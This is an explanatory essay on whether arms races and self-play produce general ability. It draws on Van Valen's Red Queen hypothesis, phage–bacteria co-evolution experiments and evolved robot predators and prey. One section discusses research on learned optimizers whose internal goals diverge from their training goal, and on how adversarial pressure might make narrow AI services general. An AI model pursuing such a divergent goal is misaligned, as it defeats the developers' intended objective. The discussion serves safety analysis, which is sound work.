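# Adversarial co-evolution and self-play: do arms races produce general ability?

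## The question and the ideas it rests on

A narrow service is an AI system that people build and use for one bounded task. One example is a payment-fraud detector, which flags card payments that a thief probably made. Most narrow services have tasks that don't change. A system that reads handwritten digits, for example, will face the same ten digits next year. But a fraud detector has opponents. Once it catches one trick, thieves drop it and look for another, and the bank retrains the detector on whatever they find.

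If this goes on for years, the detector might become more and more general. To keep up, it would have to learn how shops work, how people spend and how thieves plan, until it had something close to an all-purpose skill at outwitting people. Or it might settle into a specialty, becoming excellent at detecting fraud but useless at anything else, and eventually changing little.

Biologists call the underlying process co-evolution, in which two or more parties change as each adapts to the others. Parasites and hosts co-evolve, and so do flowers and the insects that pollinate them. Co-evolution between opponents is an arms race, whatever its outcome. Machine-learning researchers can start an arms race with a single program through self-play, which means training a system against itself, its past versions or close relatives. Self-play is appealing because the opponent gets better whenever the learner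 does, so no human teacher has to supply harder and harder lessons.

Many of these contests are close to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Chess is zero-sum, but fraud is only roughly so, because an honest customer also loses when the detector blocks the wrong card. A set of strategies is an equilibrium when no side can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when both choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. Against such a player, every move is equally likely to win, lose or draw, so changing strategy doesn't help. An arms race that reaches an equilibrium can stop there, but two players who keep reacting to each other may never reach one.

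### Why species keep running

The best-known account of an endless arms race comes from the study of fossils. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law", which examined whether a group's risk of extinction changes as it gets older. He used the lifespans of about 25,000 groups of organisms (the count given in Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*).

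His evidence was many survivorship curves. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a blog post explaining the paper, notes that each curve plots the logarithm of the number of surviving groups against age, and that most are close to straight lines. A straight line on this scale means a constant rate of loss. If N₀ groups start out and die off at a constant rate δ, then N₀e^(−δt) remain after time t, and the logarithm of that is log N₀ − δt, a line with slope −δ. For example, if 1,000 genera start out and a tenth of the survivors vanish every million years, 900 remain after the first million years, then 810, then 729. At a constant rate of loss, a genus that has lasted fifty million years is as likely to vanish in the next million as one that has just appeared.

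The extinction rate does differ between kinds of organisms. Early trilobites, for instance, died out about twice as fast as late ones. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, Van Valen later restated the result as a probability of extinction that is constant within an ecologically similar group but differs between groups.

A lineage's age makes it neither more resistant to extinction nor more vulnerable, according to UChicago News' *Leigh Van Valen, evolutionary theorist and paleobiology pioneer, 1935-2010*. This is odd if natural selection keeps making species better at surviving, because older lineages have had longer to improve and should die out less often. Van Valen's explanation was that a species lives among other species that are also adapting, so its competitors, predators and parasites cancel out whatever it gains. He wrote that the effective environment of any such group "deteriorates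 at a stochastic constant rate", meaning a rate that varies randomly around a fixed average. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. He thought that changes in climate or geology could contribute, but that living opponents were enough to keep the process going.

Van Valen gave the hypothesis a more exact form in 1980, in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*. He started with a forest, where sunlight that one plant absorbs is gone for every other plant, and animals, fungi and microbes can burn each carbon atom that the plants fix only once. If the total supply of energy is roughly constant, one species' gain equals the combined net loss of all the species it interacts with. That is a zero-sum game with a huge number of players and no final payoff. Van Valen had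 already written in 1973 that "no species can ever win", in a passage reproduced in OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen*.

In Red Queen dynamics, a species must constantly adapt just to keep its standing against opponents that are also adapting. The argument doesn't imply that these adaptations add up to greater complexity. It concerns a species' share of the energy, which the species can defend by evolving a new organ or a thicker shell, going back to a defence its ancestors used, or losing a part that uses too much energy. Van Valen even remarked that the best strategy "may be not to evolve". The hypothesis also allows for progress, because species can improve in absolute terms even if their standing relative to their opponents stays the same.

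The rough-skinned newt and the garter snake that eats it are a good example of an arms race. The newt's skin contains a nerve poison. Where the two animals live together, the newts make far more poison than they would need to kill any other predator, and the snakes survive it. Both animals have changed a great deal, but the most resistant snakes crawl more slowly than other garter snakes, and neither animal seems to have become more versatile.

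Some later findings count against the hypothesis. According to the science magazine Nautilus, researchers at the University of Zurich modelled 20,000 fossils of sharks and rays from the past 145 million years and found that the law of constant extinction doesn't hold for these animals, because a species' age affects its risk of extinction. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) built a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes. They also dispute the assumption that species compete for a fixed pool of resources, since species that cooperate can make an ecosystem more productive and so enlarge the pool. Van Valen himself had excluded the first occupants of a new island or lake from the hypothesis. The three-species game matters most for the fraud detector because, if it is any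 guide, opponents who adapt today may eventually stop adapting, and the arms race may end.

### Two games with the same score

The two sides' record against each other stays flat whether both improve at the same pace or neither improves. Two small games illustrate this problem.

In "higher number wins", each player holds a number and the higher number wins. Ann starts with 1, Ben answers with 2, Ann goes to 3, Ben to 4, and so on, with one game after each answer. Whoever changed last wins, so each player wins half the games. Ann and Ben then play rock-paper-scissors the same way, each in turn switching to the move that beats the other's current one. Ann starts with rock, Ben answers with paper, Ann with scissors, and Ben with rock. The wins alternate as before, so someone who saw only the results could not tell the two games apart.

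The difference appears when a player meets the other's old strategies. After turn 12, Ben holds the number 12 in one game and scissors in the other. Here is how he does against everything Ann has tried:

| Ann's strategy from turn | Ben's 12 against her number | Ben's scissors against her move |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | beats 11 | beats paper |
| 9 | beats 9 | draws with scissors |
| 7 | beats 7 | loses to rock |
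| 5 | beats 5 | beats paper |
| 3 | beats 3 | draws with scissors |
| 1 | beats 1 | loses to rock |

In the number game, Ben wins all six matches. In rock-paper-scissors he wins two, draws two and loses two, which is about what he would get by picking moves at random. Testing him only against Ann's latest strategy would miss this difference, because he beats that strategy in both games. A fair test needs an opponent archive, a store of past opponents that new versions must also face. Biologists similarly test bacteria and viruses against past and future opponents.

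The number game is a case of escalation, in which later versions also beat the opponents that earlier versions faced. Rock-paper-scissors played this way is a case of cycling, in which strategies replace one another and old ones return. Arms races can also end in settling, where neither side changes much any more. Tic-tac-toe settles quickly because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, and two players who know them always draw. The number game would settle too if its rules capped the numbers at 100.

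### What "general" could mean

An arms race can escalate without producing general ability. Ben's 12 beats every smaller number, but he has only learned to add one to whatever number Ann holds. "General ability" can mean at least three different things, and a system may have one without the others.

Robustness across opponents means doing well at the same task against opponents the system never met in training. A fraud detector is robust in this way if it catches a gang whose method is not in its training data. Transfer means that training on one task improves performance on others. The detector would show transfer if years of training on card fraud also made it better at spotting fake insurance claims.

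Internal search or learning means planning or learning procedures that form inside the trained system. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate it with a maze. Training that rewards a program for getting through one long maze could produce either a memorized list of turns or a procedure for finding a path through any maze. The two programs behave identically in that one maze, but if the maze is complicated enough, the procedure takes less space to write down than the list.

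Good results alone don't establish internal search. Hubinger and colleagues define it by what happens inside the system, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for anything. Search that programmers write by hand doesn't count either. The best chess and Go programs of the time relied on a hand-coded tree search guided by trained networks, and competition improved only the networks.

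### Why it matters for AI safety

At least one proposal for safe AI depends on narrow services staying narrow. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people could get the value of a general-purpose AI from many bounded services, including services that develop new services, instead of from one general agent. One example is a translation service, which takes in text, returns a translation, and is then finished. It might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry and still do nothing except translate.

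Drexler also gave a reason to expect such systems to keep to their task. Abilities use computing power, so a developer who optimizes hard for one bounded task, and accounts for that use, will remove whatever the task doesn't need. In his comparison, engineers who perfect a race car end up with a vehicle that cannot carry a load of passengers.

This is a strong argument for the stable specialty, but it is incomplete when the task involves opponents. Optimization removes only abilities that don't help with the task. If a model of how thieves plan helps a system catch them, harder optimization will improve that model. Drexler would probably answer that skills are separate from goals. He argued that even open-ended learning and human-like skills need not bring dangerous goals, and that developers could extract skills from a broad learner into compact systems for bounded tasks. But he granted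 that flexible, adaptive action in the physical world or among people carries risks that skill at theorem proving does not.

Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to worry about learned optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves search for actions or plans that serve some goal. That goal may differ from the one the developers trained for. For example, a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek red things instead. In a maze with blue doors, it would then navigate competently to a red object rather than a door.

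When would training produce a system like that? They expect it mostly in varied environments, and offer a small model to show why. Suppose a system will face N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a fixed budget P of "optimization power", measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend the whole budget on ready-made responses, which gives P/N bits to each situation. Or it can spend part of the budget, f(x), on building a search procedure that contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

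(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Search pays off when x is greater than f(x)/N, or in other words when N is greater than f(x)/x. To put made-up numbers on it, let P be 1,000 and let a 10-bit search procedure cost 500. With 10 situations, ready-made responses give 100 bits each and the search option only 60. With 100 situations, it is 10 against 15, and search wins. The break-even point is 50.

Hubinger and colleagues rightly call this a toy model. It assumes that no two situations share anything useful, and that the work needed to build a search procedure doesn't depend on how many situations there are. Training also has to reach the search procedure by small steps that each help, and a partly built planner may not help at all. But another of their arguments applies directly to fraud. People plan, so a system that predicts people may need some machinery for reasoning about planning, and it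 could reuse that machinery to make its own plans.

One remedy they suggest is to keep tasks highly restricted, for example by building many separate services. That is Drexler's proposal again, and as a remedy it works only while the tasks stay restricted. An opponent who adapts might undo the restriction, by a chain of steps like this:

1. The opponent keeps putting the system into new situations.
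2. Those situations need different responses, so N grows.
3. Once N is large enough, search inside the system beats stored responses.
4. Training finds a search procedure, and the narrow service now contains a general one.

This is a hypothesis to test, and any of the steps could fail. Ann and Ben's games show two ways N can stay small. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent keeps changing forever, but there are only three situations to prepare for. In the number game, every opponent is new, but one rule, "go higher", answers all of them. The number of different answers the opponent requires is what matters, and it has little to do with how often the opponent changes.

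The third step can also fail when the training process does the adapting. If a bank retrains its detector every week and keeps pace with the thieves, the detector gains little from doing its own search. For the whole chain to hold, the contest would have to be open-ended, or close to it. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and learnable results with no fixed end point, and they have tried to define the term formally.

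## Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Most laboratory studies of co-evolution use lytic phages, which multiply inside a cell and then burst it open. To enter a cell, a phage must attach its tail fibres to a particular molecule on the cell's surface, called the receptor. Bacteria can resist by altering or losing the receptor, and phages can overcome this resistance by altering their tail fibres or attaching to a different receptor.

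Phages and bacteria, unlike newts and snakes, survive freezing, so a biologist can store samples from every stage of their arms race and thaw them later. The samples form an archive of past opponents, like the one needed to test Ann and Ben fairly.

### How a time-shift experiment works

Researchers put bacteria and phages in a tube of broth and let them evolve together. Every few days they move part of the mixture into fresh broth and freeze a sample. Later they thaw bacteria from one date, say day 10, and expose them to phages from day 5, day 10 and day 15. They typically test a dozen bacterial colonies from each sample and count how many the phages can infect. The day-15 phages come from the future of the day-10 bacteria and have had five more days to adapt to their descendants.

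Each outcome leaves its own pattern. The percentages here are invented, and give the share of day-10 bacteria that each set of phages can infect:

| Outcome | Phages from day 5 | Phages from day 10 | Phages from day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Cycling, bacteria a step ahead | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Cycling, phages a step ahead | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Settling | 20% | 20% | 20% |

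Escalation leaves a slope and cycling leaves a wave. The trouble is that a short piece of a wave also looks like a slope, as Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, point out. They model a very simple cycle, in which each side has one gene with two variants, and a parasite infects only hosts whose variant matches its own. If each sample comes from a single moment, the share of hosts that the parasites can infect is

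W(D) = 1/2 + A·A′·cos(C − B·D)

Here D is the time shift, meaning how much later than the hosts the parasites come from. A and A′ are the sizes of the swings in the two populations, B is the speed of the cycle, and C is how far the parasites lag behind the hosts.

Suppose that a cycle takes 20 days, the parasites lag by 5 days, and A and A′ are both 0.3. Parasites from two days earlier infect 45% of the hosts, contemporary ones 50%, and parasites from two days later 55%. Parasites from 15 days later infect only 41%, which would be very surprising if parasites were steadily improving, so a study that sampled only the first three time points would mistake the cycle for escalation.

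### Wider ranges or changing ones

Biologists call the sloping pattern arms race dynamics and the wave fluctuating selection. Both are arms races in the wider sense of the term, but only arms race dynamics produces generalists.

Under arms race dynamics, each new defence adds to the old ones. Bacteria come to resist more and more phages, and phages come to infect more and more bacteria. Each type's range contains the range of the type before it, according to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025).

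Under fluctuating selection, phages that can infect the most common bacteria do best. Rare bacteria therefore have an advantage and spread until they become common and are targeted in turn. When a phage becomes rare, defences against it bring little benefit, and the bacteria lose them. The population may contain many different specialists, but its individual members don't become more general.

Whether a generalist is possible depends on genetics. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) describes two standard models. In the matching-alleles model, a parasite must fit its host as a key fits a lock, so a parasite that can infect one type of host can't infect the others. In the gene-for-gene model, a host resists only if it recognises something about the parasite, so a parasite with no recognisable features left could infect every host. Most of the evidence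 from phages fits the second model better. Phages and bacteria can therefore become generalists, though doing so may not improve their fitness.

### What happened in the test tubes

Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, report that the contests in early studies, mostly of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, stopped after 0.5 to 1.5 cycles. In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then evolve a way around it. In a contest that stopped after half a cycle, the bacteria became resistant and the phages never evolved a way around the resistance.

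The biologists Lenski and Levin attributed the imbalance to bacteria having more useful mutations available than phages do. Many different mutations will change or remove the receptor a phage attaches to, but a phage needs one of the few that let it attach to the altered receptor or to a new one. For a 15-millilitre culture with a million phages per millilitre, they estimated that suitable phage mutants appear at a rate of 0.000016 per hour, or one every 62,500 hours, which is more than seven years. Phages often survived anyway, and Dennehy thinks the most likely reason is that some susceptible bacteria survived in films on the walls of the vessel. When researchers prevented such films, the phages died out.

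These early contests may have been unusually short. The *E. coli* strain had spent a long time in laboratories and was known to have defects in its surface molecules, and the phages had specialised on it. In a later experiment, the phage λ evolved the ability to use a second receptor, and a long arms race followed.

Buckling and Rainey (2002) used a different pair, the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2, which continued to coevolve. According to Gandon and colleagues' summary of the time-shift results, phages from about 14 bacterial generations in the past infected fewer bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from equally far in the future infected more. Buckling and Rainey also tested longer time shifts, and the results were consistent with the same trend. Both species had become more general, in that the phages could infect a wider range of bacteria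 and the bacteria could resist a wider range of phages.

But the escalation didn't last. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (Hall and colleagues, 2011) followed the same bacterium and phage over a longer period. Koskella and Brockhurst put the escalating phase at the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations. After that, the range of bacteria the phages could infect and the range of phages the bacteria could resist both levelled off, and fluctuating selection replaced escalation. A shortage of mutations can't explain this, because some populations contained phages that could infect every bacterium tested, or bacteria that could resist every phage tested, but these generalists didn't take over.

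Whether escalation happens depends on the surroundings. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015) put the same bacterium and phage into trays of sterilised compost to which they had returned a natural community of soil microbes. They left some trays alone and stirred others daily with a spatula. In a third treatment, they continuously shook bottles of soil and water. Each treatment had six populations with phages and ran for about two weeks.

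In the trays, stirred or not, the bacteria were most resistant to phages from their own time, which is a sign of fluctuating selection. In the shaken bottles, resistance and infectivity both rose steadily. Gómez and colleagues argue that mixing exposes bacteria to more phages, which makes broad resistance more useful. This fits their simulations, in which mixing moved the bacteria from fluctuation towards escalation if infection was fairly unlikely, and never moved them the other way.

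They also checked whether denser populations could be responsible, by adding nutrient broth to still soil. The bacteria multiplied, but the fluctuation continued. However, the broth reduced the number of phages, whereas mixing had increased it, which weakens this check. The bottles were also wetter than the trays and got fresh soil and water every five days. Mixing is still the most natural explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate it completely.

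Conditions outside the laboratory may be more like those in the trays. Jdeed and colleagues describe a study in which researchers collected phages every month from eight horse chestnut trees and found signs of fluctuating selection. Biologists also found fluctuations in water fleas and their bacterial parasites, revived from about 30 years of pond sediment. The presence of other species can prevent most of the adaptation. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs*, 54% of *Ochrobactrum* bacteria living without other bacterial species resisted the original phage by week two. In a mixed community, resistance appeared only at week six, in 4% of them.

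Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, found that more varied phages led bacteria to evolve less general defences. They grew *P. fluorescens* for twelve days with one of two phages or with both, using twelve populations per treatment. The two phages differed by only eight small genetic changes.

Each phage alone produced an arms race. With the first phage, the bacteria's estimated susceptibility fell from 3.2% on day 4 to 0.3% on day 8 and then levelled off. With both phages present, the bacteria evolved strong resistance by day 4 and then stopped improving, while the phages evolved to infect a growing share of the bacteria around them.

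Castledine and colleagues suggest that mutations that protect against both phages are rare or too harmful to the bacteria in other ways. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, a larger number of different situations favours a general solution. This can only happen if such a solution can be found and its drawbacks are not too great. The experiment lasted only twelve days, though, and earlier work suggests that bacteria cope better when they meet different phages one after another.

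### Why escalation ends

The mutations that give *P. fluorescens* broad resistance to phages also slow its growth, because they alter surface molecules that it needs for other things. Poullain, Gandon and colleagues (2008), in *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions*, measured a drawback of broad infectivity in individual phages.

An invented example shows when broader resistance makes up for slower growth. Suppose a pond contains phages of types A and B. Specialist bacteria resist only A, and their numbers double every day if no B phages kill them. Generalists resist both types, but their altered surface slows their growth, so their numbers multiply by only 1.6 a day. Each bacterium has a chance m of meeting a B phage on any day, and such a meeting kills a specialist. On average, specialists then multiply by 2(1 − m) a day, so they outgrow generalists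 if m is below 20%.

At m = 10%, the specialists multiply by 1.8 each day and gain 12.5% on the generalists. If they start as 1% of the population, they become the majority after about forty days. At m = 30%, they multiply by only 1.4, and the generalists win. The break-even value of m is always the fraction of growth lost by being a generalist, which here is 0.4 out of 2, or 20%.

The specialists may not stay common. Once they are common, the B phages have plenty of cells to infect, so m rises and resistance to B becomes an advantage again. If a fast-growing bacterium that resists only B appears, it can spread in turn, producing fluctuating selection in the pond.

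This arithmetic accounts for much of what happened in the experiments. Shaking raises m and so favours generalists. Extra food can reduce the fitness lost to resistance, which lowers the break-even point. *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) found that more nutrients moved bacteria and phages from fluctuation to escalation, although broth had no such effect in Gómez and colleagues' soil. If each further defence reduces fitness more than the last, escalation should stop partway, as Hall and colleagues observed. Drexler's race car is a similar case.

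How much resistance harms a bacterium also depends on which part of the cell the phage uses. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, some phages attach to pili, the hair-like structures the bacterium moves with, and others to molecules in its outer membrane. Jdeed and colleagues report that the phages using pili produced fluctuating selection, because bacteria without pili move badly, while the others produced an arms race. Laboratory experiments can also miss the harm. One plant bacterium seems no worse off in a flask without its pili, but on a plant it needs them to hold on to the leaves.

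One side can also win an arms race because it has more to lose. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle in their 1979 paper, *Arms races between and within species*. The idea comes from Aesop, according to Wiktionary's entry for *life-dinner principle*. A rabbit that loses the race dies, but a fox that loses only misses a meal. Selection therefore acts more strongly on rabbits, and they may out-evolve foxes.

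The principle fits phages only loosely. A bacterium that loses dies, whereas phages that can't infect resistant cells can live off any susceptible ones that remain. Once those are gone, the phages' survival is also at stake.

Dawkins and Krebs listed four possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum that keeps the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a local optimum together, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Or the two sides may cycle without reaching a stable end. In the early *E. coli* contests, the bacteria came close to driving the phages extinct whenever the phages ran out of susceptible cells, while the *Pseudomonas* contest turned into cycling.

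### How far the generality reaches

The generalists in these experiments are general only in a narrow sense. Researchers took Φ2 phages that had evolved alongside *P. fluorescens* SBW25, the strain in the experiments above, and tested them on bacteria from their own populations and from others. All the phages could infect a wider range of these bacteria than their ancestor could, but none could infect any of a large set of other strains of the same species.

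Natural phages have had far longer to adapt, and many are still specialists. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae* (Le Bris, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 42 phages on 138 strains of that bacterium. A phage that could infect one strain had a 92% chance of infecting others with the same type of outer capsule, but most of these phages probably can't infect many strains with other capsule types.

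The bacteria's robustness is also uneven. Before their main experiment, Castledine and colleagues grew bacteria with one of two phages for a day, then tested the resistant ones against the other phage. About half of the bacteria that had become resistant to the first phage also resisted the second, which they had not encountered. None of the bacteria that had become resistant to the second phage resisted the first.

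Evolving resistance to one phage often makes bacteria worse at other tasks. Koskella and Brockhurst list cases in which resistance made bacteria worse at using carbon or more vulnerable to other phages. Some birds also have a skill that doesn't transfer. Dawkins and Krebs discuss why the birds that cuckoos exploit are so good at spotting a cuckoo's egg and so bad at spotting the chick that hatches from it.

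CRISPR, a defence system found in over 40% of bacteria, is the nearest thing they have to internal learning. A cell with CRISPR can store a piece of an invading phage's DNA in its own genome and use it to recognise that phage later. In one experiment with *Streptococcus*, every cell had stored at least one such piece after a week with a phage. The cells already had CRISPR when the experiment began, so the contest only supplied DNA for them to store. CRISPR itself probably evolved under pressure from phages over a far longer time, but it still only enables cells to learn to recognise foreign DNA.

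## Simulated predators and prey

Bacteria resist phages mostly by changing their surface molecules, so experiments on them reveal little about whether an arms race improves behaviour. Simulated robots suit that question better, because an experimenter can save every generation exactly and decide what each side can sense. Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998) tested, mostly in simulation, whether a chase between two small wheeled robots would escalate.

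### A chase that went in circles

The chase took place in a square arena 47 centimetres wide, with high white walls. The prey could drive at 160 millimetres per second, twice as fast as the predator. Both robots had eight infrared sensors, which detected objects up to 3 or 4 centimetres away. Only the predator had a camera, with a 36-degree field of view. It could detect the prey from across the arena because the prey carried a black peg that stood out against the walls.

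A small neural network controlled each robot. It connected the sensors directly to the two wheels and updated their speeds ten times a second. The predator's network had 32 adjustable numbers and the prey's had 22, each stored as eight bits in an artificial genome. Evolution could change these numbers but not the design of the network or the body.

Nolfi and Floreano started with 100 random predators and 100 random prey. Each robot played ten matches, normally against the best opponents from the ten previous generations. The predator scored a point if it touched the prey within 50 seconds, and otherwise the prey scored. The best 20 robots in each population then had five offspring each, and every bit in an offspring's genome had a 2% chance of mutating. There were ten runs of 100 generations each. Nolfi and Floreano repeated this basic experiment with physical robots and found no significant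 difference in performance, although some fragile strategies failed in the noisier real world.

To measure progress, they held a Master Tournament, in which the best robot of each generation met the best opponent of every generation. This is a time-shift experiment like those with bacteria, but it leaves out no generation. If the contest had escalated, robots would have beaten nearly all opponents from earlier generations, but performance averaged over the ten runs didn't rise. Individual runs had periods of improvement, followed by sudden drops.

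In all ten runs, the predators kept returning to the same two kinds of strategy, and so did the prey. A predator either chased the prey or stayed roughly where it was and struck when the prey came close. The prey either kept still near a wall or drove around fast. Each strategy usually beat one of the opponent's strategies and lost to the other:

| | Prey keeps still | Prey drives around fast |
|---|---|---|
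| **Predator chases** | Predator usually wins | Prey usually wins |
| **Predator waits** | Prey usually wins | Predator usually wins |

Suppose the predators chase and the prey keep still. The prey do better by driving around, and once they do, the predators do better by waiting. Against waiting predators, the prey do better by keeping still, so the predators go back to chasing and the cycle repeats. In the best run, fast prey appeared in generation 21, disappeared about 15 generations later, and returned in generations 58 and 98.

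Plots of such tournaments aren't enough to establish cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved populations that played rock-paper-scissors and found that an irregular patchwork of wins and losses could come from irregular cycling or from random drift. In the literature, they found 22 plots of matches against past opponents. Ten were patchworks, and none had the regular diagonal bands that a steady cycle would produce. Cartlidge and Bullock's warning applies to Nolfi and Floreano's plots, but Nolfi and Floreano also observed the robots' behavior and could explain why each strategy gave way to the next, which makes their case for cycling much stronger than the plots alone would.

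### Other ways to stop learning

Besides cycling, another known failure of competitive co-evolution is that one side gets so far ahead that neither can learn from the matches. If every prey escapes from every predator, all 100 predators score zero, and choosing the "best" 20 amounts to choosing at random. The prey all have perfect scores, so selection among them is random too. Cartlidge and Bullock call this disengagement. A predator that could catch these prey may be possible, but selection no longer moves the population towards it. A chess beginner who plays only grandmasters has much the same problem, since losing every game does little to show which moves were better.

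Both sides may also get stuck at a mediocre level, even though much better play is possible, because every small change makes a player worse at first. For example, two tennis players with weak backhands who practise only with each other may play close, lively matches for years without improving. Neither has a shot that reliably reaches the other's backhand, and a player who tries to learn one loses points for the first few weeks.

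The task itself may have caused some of these failures. *Neuroevolution in Games* (2014), a review of evolved neural networks in games, suggests that the predator-prey tasks in earlier research may have had no room for more sophisticated strategies. It argues that modern video games might have more room for them.

Nolfi and Floreano's results support this in part. Some prey moved in slow circles until they detected a predator and then fled at speed, which in principle works against both predators that chase and predators that wait. But the prey had no sensors facing the rear left or rear right, so they often noticed a predator too late. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view, both sides improved over the generations against the full set of opponents. The prey could now refine their way of escaping instead of abandoning it. This modest change to one side's sensors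 replaced the cycling with escalation, at least for the 100 generations of the experiment.

A more varied environment had less effect. When the robots faced five arenas with different shapes and obstacles, some runs improved, but the average rose only slightly and for only about 20 generations. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that, as they had expected, a richer environment may delay cycling. They reasoned that skills such as avoiding obstacles remain useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden change of strategy that loses such a skill is less likely to succeed.

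### Keeping the old opponents

In 1997, the computer scientists Rosin and Belew proposed a remedy for cycling. Evolutionary programs already saved good individuals as parents for the next generation. Rosin and Belew argued for also keeping them as test opponents for as long as necessary. Their "Hall of Fame" archive holds the best individual from every generation. A strategy that beats only the current opponents can't easily spread if it also has to beat opponents from fifty generations ago. Trainers of game programs later built leagues of opponents partly for the same reason.

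Nolfi and Floreano tried this with their original robots, drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all earlier generations. Performance in the Master Tournament now rose steadily, to nearly the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before but kept them longer and refined them.

The more demanding test matched the best robots from the archive runs against the best from the ordinary runs. The archive robots tended to be more general, but by less than the tournament results had suggested. When the prey had cameras, the archive again improved the tournament scores, but robots from the ordinary runs tended to beat the archive robots in direct matches. The results varied a lot between runs, so neither comparison is conclusive.

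An archive of past opponents can become less useful as it grows. By generation 100, only about one in ten randomly drawn opponents comes from the latest ten generations, so a robot gains little from learning to beat the newest and possibly strongest ones. Archived opponents also stop adapting, so a robot may learn their particular weaknesses and score better against the archive without improving against unfamiliar opponents.

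### Why a simple strategy may be enough

Nolfi and Floreano next tested whether an arms race could produce opponents that ordinary evolution couldn't beat. They took the best prey from a co-evolution experiment, kept it fixed, and evolved new predators against it from scratch, then did the same with the roles reversed. In three of the four set-ups they examined, the new predators or prey quickly evolved to win, even against opponents that had become steadily more general over many generations.

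The exception was an arena with 13 obstacles, where both robots carried lamps and sensed each other's light. In eight of ten runs, predators that evolved against a fixed prey ended up catching it less than 15% of the time. In nine of ten runs, the best co-evolved predators caught the best co-evolved prey at least 25% of the time. Almost all the predators evolving against a fixed prey scored zero at the start, the same problem the chess beginner had. Co-evolution avoids this by starting with prey that are easy to catch. But new prey learned to escape from the best co-evolved predators.

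So a simple specialist could nearly always beat a complex generalist, even though it might lose to almost every other opponent. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that no fully general strategy may exist for some tasks. If so, a population does best with strategies that suit the current opponent and can change into different ones after a few mutations. Cycling is then a sensible response, not a failure of the search. Broad resistance can slow growth in bacteria, but generality was a disadvantage in these robots even without such a penalty, because a population could produce a specialist more easily than it could find one strategy that worked against every opponent.

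That argument depends on how quickly each side can change. A specialist succeeds only until its opponent switches strategy, and a population needs several generations to adapt. A robot that could recognise its opponent's strategy and change its own during the match would avoid this delay. Nolfi and Floreano suggested that cycling might therefore favour adaptation within a robot's lifetime. They also suggested that cycling would make this adaptation easier to evolve, because it would already have produced robots that needed only small changes to switch strategies.

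If they are right, even a contest that cycles through the same strategies could lead to learning during a robot's lifetime. But none of the robots in these experiments could learn that way, so this remained a hypothesis. The learning might also be very limited, because a predator that has to tell fast prey from motionless prey needs only two stored strategies and a rule for choosing between them, not a general ability to plan.

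### Progress for 100,000 generations

Twenty-one years later, Simione and Nolfi sustained escalation for much longer by changing which robots survived (*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, 2019). They simulated larger robots in a three-metre arena. Each robot had 25 sensory neurons, ten internal neurons that could retain information over time, and two neurons that controlled movement. The simulation also included fatigue, so constantly driving at full speed was a poor strategy.

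There were 80 predators and 80 prey. Suppose it was the predators' turn to evolve:

1. The program sorted the prey into ten groups, according to which predators did well against them, and took the best prey from each group.
2. It picked the predator that did best against each of these ten prey.
3. The ten chosen predators evolved for 100 generations against the ten chosen prey, which stayed fixed.
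4. The program then tested these ten and the original 80 predators against all 80 prey, including the 70 that the evolving predators had not trained against. It kept the best 80 predators, giving more credit for doing well against strong prey.

The last step removes opportunists, robots that improve against their training opponents but get worse against the rest. An opportunist might catch nine of the ten training prey but only 28 of the other 70, or 37 in all. A steadier predator might catch six of the ten and 42 of the 70, or 48 in all. In ordinary co-evolution against those ten prey, the opportunist would win. Machine-learning researchers use a similar check when they test a model on data they kept out of its training.

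Simione and Nolfi co-evolved simulated predators and prey for 150,000 generations, five times. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and predators scored higher the sooner they caught their prey. The final predators averaged about 0.25 against prey of their own time but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey averaged about 0.75 against predators of their own time and about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000.

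They also tested whether robots improved against opponents from later generations. Predators made measurable progress against the final generation of prey until about generation 80,000, and prey made progress against the final predators until about generation 120,000. When every robot instead evolved against the whole opposing population, with no opponents held back for a later check, the robots kept adapting to their current opponents but made no lasting progress of either kind. Robots evolved with the full method did better against opponents from the other versions of the experiment than against opponents also evolved with it.

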